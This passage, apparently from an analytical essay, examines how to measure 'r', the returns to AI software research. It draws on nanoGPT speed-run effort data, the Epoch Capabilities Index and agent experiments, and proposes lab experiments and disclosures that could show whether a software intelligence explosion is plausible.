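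Different methods give different estimates even when they measure the same thing. For 2019 to 2023, the retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues predict a 2.85-fold gain in operations, while the average rate from the speed run implies 6.77-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the higher estimate is 1.8 times the lower one, a larger ratio than the 1.4 between an r of 1.7 and an r of 1.2. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* suggests several reasons for the mismatch, including speed-run tricks that don't work in larger models and innovations that the experiments missed.

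### The effort behind the speed-run records

The speed run is still valuable because METR (2026) tried to estimate the work that went into it. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the hours spent on each record from the code and the discussion around it. The total up to April 2026 was about 1,650 hours, or about $250,000 at $150 an hour.

| Period | Improvement in speed | Hours of work | Cost of each 1% |
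|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | About 14-fold | About 330 | About $200 |
| January 2025 to April 2026 | 2.3-fold | About 1,300 | About $2,500 |

The recorded effort per 1% improvement rose about twelvefold from the first period to the second, but this overstates any fall in returns. Most of the early records used techniques that other researchers had already developed, and the table leaves out the hours those researchers spent. METR estimates that an original change takes about eight times as much effort per 1% as a copied one, so much of the increase happened because contributors ran out of ideas to copy and had to do more of the research themselves.

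Since January 2025, each 1% improvement has taken about 16 hours, with no clear trend, while training time has fallen from about 3 minutes to 1.5. Under the law of motion, a constant number of hours per 1% means that beta is close to zero, which would make r very large. METR doubts that such stability would last over a wider range. If lambda is one, the hours needed for each 1% should have risen by about 50% as training time halved at an r of 1.7, and by about 78% at an r of 1.2 (arithmetic).

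The effort estimates may not be good enough to detect such a rise. For six records that METR asked about, the two contributors reported about 140 hours in total, 58% more than the language model had estimated. The model did worst on records that needed a lot of experimentation. Both contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and failed ideas leave little trace in the final code. If later records took more failed attempts, the model could have missed the increase, and METR's single correction for the average underestimate wouldn't reveal it.

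Using cumulative effort gives a different answer. Cumulative hours on the speed run grew about fivefold after January 2025, or 2.3 doublings, while speed doubled 1.2 times, which gives an r of about 0.5. But this count starts from zero in May 2024, and so leaves out the years of earlier research that the contributors relied on. If we add 10,000 hours for that research (an invented figure), r becomes about 7. The same records are therefore consistent with almost any r, and 1.2 doublings of speed are too few to show a trend.

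METR also looked for changes of pace in six other series on algorithms and optimisation, and found no clear acceleration in any. Two have slowed down a lot. Some algorithms for optimisation problems that involve whole numbers used to double in speed each year, but the last four yearly releases of Gurobi, a commercial program for such problems, were faster by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%. The best proven exponent for multiplying large matrices, which describes how fast the number of operations grows with matrix size, fell from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990. The six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024.

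The exponent for matrix multiplication can't go below 2, because a computer has to write down every entry of the answer. Progress has nearly stopped at 2.37, well above 2, although the true minimum may also be higher than 2. An early drop in r might look like this, but METR's series don't include the amount of research behind them, so progress may have slowed because fewer people are working on the problem.

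### A steady index while inputs grow

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers much more of what AI can do than a contest to train a small model does. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including this index, and reasoning models seem to have caused it. The highest score on the index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, by about 14 to 16 points a year.

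Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, so a gain of 14 to 16 points a year corresponds to a 9- to 12-fold increase in compute and software combined. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would leave software improving about 1.7- to 2.9-fold a year. If research input grew threefold a year, r would be between 0.5 and 1.0. But data on training compute since 2024 are scarce. If compute grew only threefold a year, software would have improved 2.9- to 3.9-fold a year, and the same growth in research input would put r between about 1.0 and 1.2. The combined increase, software improvement and r are all calculated.

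To tell whether r is falling, we mainly need to know whether growth in research input has sped up. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Steady growth at those rates and a steadily rising index would fit a constant r.

AI agents, which carry out research tasks such as coding with little supervision, could change this. Cunningham and colleagues, like Ho and Whitfill, weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. The table shows what would happen to r if OpenAI's compute for internal coding, which grew 100-fold over six months, kept growing at that pace for a year while software and all other inputs grew threefold.

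| Average share of research spending that goes to running agents | Growth of research input | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 1% | 3.3-fold | 0.93 |
| 10% | 6.8-fold | 0.58 |

Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this share. Without it, we can't tell whether a steady index means that r has barely changed or that it has fallen by 40%.

### Other reasons for a steady pace

The calculation with spending shares assumes that agents' contribution to research is worth what laboratories spend on them. But agents may contribute much less than their use of compute suggests.

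*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026) reports how much of Anthropic's research its AI model Claude now does. As Tadepalli explains, Favaro and Wright divide the company's work on models into 378 kinds of task, weight each by the staff time it takes, and rate how far AI has automated it. Claude "led" 26% of the work, under human supervision, in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

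That is a striking increase, but its effect on the pace of research could be small. Suppose Claude did 26% of the work by itself, at unlimited speed and no cost. With Tadepalli's central value for how well tasks substitute for one another, research output could rise at most 2.2-fold. If tasks can't substitute at all, it could rise only 1.35-fold. And if experiments carry two-thirds of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill assume, a 2.2-fold gain in labour would raise total research input only 1.3-fold (calculated from the two models). So if the pace of research stayed the same, we could infer little about r from that.

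Direct tests of agents also suggest their contribution is modest. METR gave several models up to $10,000 each to improve on a speed-run record from March 2026. Over five days, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 found a gain of about 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that made up roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". People could have achieved the full gains for less than half the money, at $2,500 for each 1%. However, experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of most agents' spending, and METR thinks its setup was inefficient.

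Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a bigger effort in a part of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimiser. By the company's own account, agents cut the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930, in about 10,000 runs that used 14,000 hours of chip time. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), likewise interprets AI's results on real research tasks at OpenAI as flat.

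Elsewhere, AI does seem to have sped up discovery. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 security flaws in 2025 and 39 in the first seven months of 2026, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. METR suggests that people may spend more on finding security flaws, that the task may suit AI better, or that laboratories may keep improvements to their algorithms secret. Laboratories do publish some improvements, but the overall gains can be small. For example, Google DeepMind said that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1%.

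Epoch AI's index may also miss an acceleration in the skills that matter most. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd compares it with an index from Anthropic. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other agent work, while the higher end of Epoch AI's depends more on progress in mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop.

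These explanations lead to different predictions, so better data could separate them.

| Explanation for a steady pace | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| r is falling | Equally skilled teams with the same compute need a growing multiple of effort for each doubling |
| Compute limits research | Extra chips speed up progress, but extra researchers or agents alone hardly do |
| Agents add little | Agents find few improvements, while human researchers are as productive as before |
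| The index misses an acceleration | AI improves faster at coding and research than on the index |
| Laboratories keep their gains secret | Efficiency rises faster inside laboratories than in public contests |

### Varying researchers and compute

A laboratory could test most directly whether compute limits research by giving its teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment but say it would be expensive. Replacing the human staff with AI agents could make it cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

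Doubling labour or compute may be too small a change for the survey to work. Suppose lambda is one, labour and compute have equal weight, and rho is −0.4, so that each input limits what the other can do. Doubling either one alone then speeds up progress 1.38-fold, compared with 1.41-fold if they were neither complements nor substitutes. No manager can guess precisely enough to tell these cases apart. With ten times as much of one input, progress would speed up 2.4-fold in the first case and 3.2-fold in the second, so questions about tenfold increases would be much more useful.

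One round of the experiment measures lambda and the importance of each input at a single time, so it wouldn't show whether r is falling. It also provides almost no evidence about beta, because software hardly improves during a short experiment. If a laboratory repeated the experiment every year and found that doubling both inputs helped less each time, lambda would be falling, and r would fall too unless beta also fell. However, newly enlarged teams could produce the same result if they were getting worse at organising themselves. If the benefit of extra researchers shrank while doubling both inputs helped as much as before, compute would be the likely cause. That would lower r for cognitive labour but not for all inputs combined.

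### Repeating old research

An experiment on beta has to compare the same researchers at different levels of software. People can't forget what they have learned since 2019, but an AI agent can start from an old version of the code. METR suggests starting agents at a chosen point in the speed run's history and comparing their progress with the progress people made from there.

To test whether r is falling, researchers could start the same agent with the same budget from records of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 minutes, each twice as fast as the last. If r is constant, the resources needed for a 1% improvement should rise by the same factor from each starting point to the next. If that factor kept increasing, it would be evidence that r is falling.

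An agent that starts from an old record can copy later ones it has read about. METR found signs of this when it started agents from an old record of about five minutes. Copying would make early improvements look easier than they are, so r could seem to fall when it hadn't. Starting from recent records avoids most of this problem, but other agents have already contributed to some of those records. If agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, the next agent will have fewer left to find, even if people could still make progress at the old rate.

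Researchers could also retrain the best methods from each year at several fixed amounts of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for a smaller set of methods. This would supply the missing year-by-year record of progress and separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. If the yearly gain shrank at every scale while research input kept growing at the same rate, r would probably be falling. If the gain shrank only at small scales, researchers may have stopped looking for small-scale improvements. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have concentrated on methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, developers might shift their efforts to small-scale methods and could make more progress there than their past record suggests.

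### Separating data from algorithms

Much of the progress that forecasters attribute to better algorithms may have come from better training data. To find out, researchers can train an old model design separately on old and new data, then do the same with a new design. Comparing the four results shows how much each change contributes alone and how much the two contribute together.

Existing comparisons aren't this clean. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a replication of the smallest GPT-2 model matched the original's score on a common-sense test with about a tenth as much training text. However, the original probably trained on the same text many times, while the replication used fresh text. Gundlach guesses that better data accounts for only a two- to fourfold gain when the amount of data is held fixed. The newer text may also resemble that test more closely, in which case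 the gain would be smaller on other tests.

We should expect r to fall if data supplies a growing share of progress and each new batch helps less than the last. The growing share alone wouldn't show this, because laboratories may be spending much more on data. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of that spending. If research input leaves it out, estimates of past r are too high, and a later cut in spending on data could look like a fall in r. The effect of data also varies with scale, so a comparison at one model size may not apply to another.

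### What laboratories could publish

AI companies could provide much of the missing evidence without running new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list figures they think companies could share publicly. The table lists these figures and adds an explanation of how each would help show that r is falling, and what else could produce the same pattern.

| Figure | Sign of a falling r | Other possible cause |
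|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024 | Software accounts for less of the yearly rise in capability, although research input grows as fast as before | Developers have moved their effort to improvements after initial training |
| Staff numbers, split by role and seniority | Software progress per doubling of research staff declines | New staff have less experience, or experiments have become scarcer |
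| Spending on experiments and on running agents | Total research input grows faster, but software doesn't | Agents waste much of their compute |
| Efficiency gains at several scales | Gains shrink at every scale | Researchers have changed their goals |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Human and AI researchers both find fewer improvements for the same effort | Laboratories have changed what they count as an advance |

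Data on total spending would also help if laboratories adjusted it for prices. The price of compute falls quickly while wages don't, so a laboratory that spends twice as much may get far more than twice the research input. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to construct their own price index. They also ask for a breakdown of the compute used for experiments. According to one estimate they cite, final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and little is known about how laboratories divide the rest.

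Even with perfect data, r could appear to fall when it hasn't, because the ratio of the two growth rates equals r only when growth is steady. Suppose r stays at 1.2 and lambda is one, but research input suddenly goes from growing 40% a year to tripling every year. Software growth takes time to adjust, so the ratio changes as follows (calculated from the law of motion).

| Time after research speeds up | Measured ratio | True r |
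|---|---|---|
| Just before | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Immediately after | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| 1 year | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| 2 years | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| 3 years | 1.11 | 1.20 |

A rapid increase in the use of agents could have exactly this effect. The ratio would fall well below one just as AI began to take over the research, and forecasters might conclude that a software intelligence explosion was impossible. Rearranging the law of motion gives a correction:

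r = growth rate of software / (growth rate of research input − change in the logarithm of software's growth rate per year / lambda)

In the example, this gives 1.2 at every date. In practice, it requires a good value for lambda and a measurement of how fast software progress is speeding up, which is harder to measure than the progress itself. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for when growth isn't steady as future work.

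### Evidence before automation

Some people think no measurement made before AI takes over the research will be very informative. In an online discussion of how to measure r, one participant argued that a software intelligence explosion would depend on some mental ability that people can't increase but AI can. AI might, for example, learn to find good designs with far fewer experiments. Data on human researchers would be weak evidence about r once AI could improve that ability. Even if one generation of AI failed to set off an explosion, the next might do so.

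Another participant replied that early automated researchers will probably resemble a large human workforce, especially if people still manage them. If returns to that kind of work are too low, rapid growth is less likely to start. This seems right for the period around full automation, and it is a good reason to keep measuring r now. But r could still rise later, and a longer gap between full automation and AGI would leave more time for that to happen.

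The evidence should improve as AI does more of the research, because agents' effort is easier to record than people's. A laboratory can log every attempt, including the failures that are missing from the speed-run data. Capability scores will come later than these logs, because a laboratory has to build a model before anyone can test it.

After full automation, r could become measurable quickly. With the eightfold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden expect, the first doubling of software would take about 11 days. If lambda is one and compute stays fixed, the next two doublings would take 8 and 6 days at an r of 1.7, or 13 and 16 days at an r of 0.8 (arithmetic). A laboratory that could measure efficiency without training a new model each time might distinguish these cases within six weeks. After those three doublings, software would already be eight times as efficient as on the day of automation.
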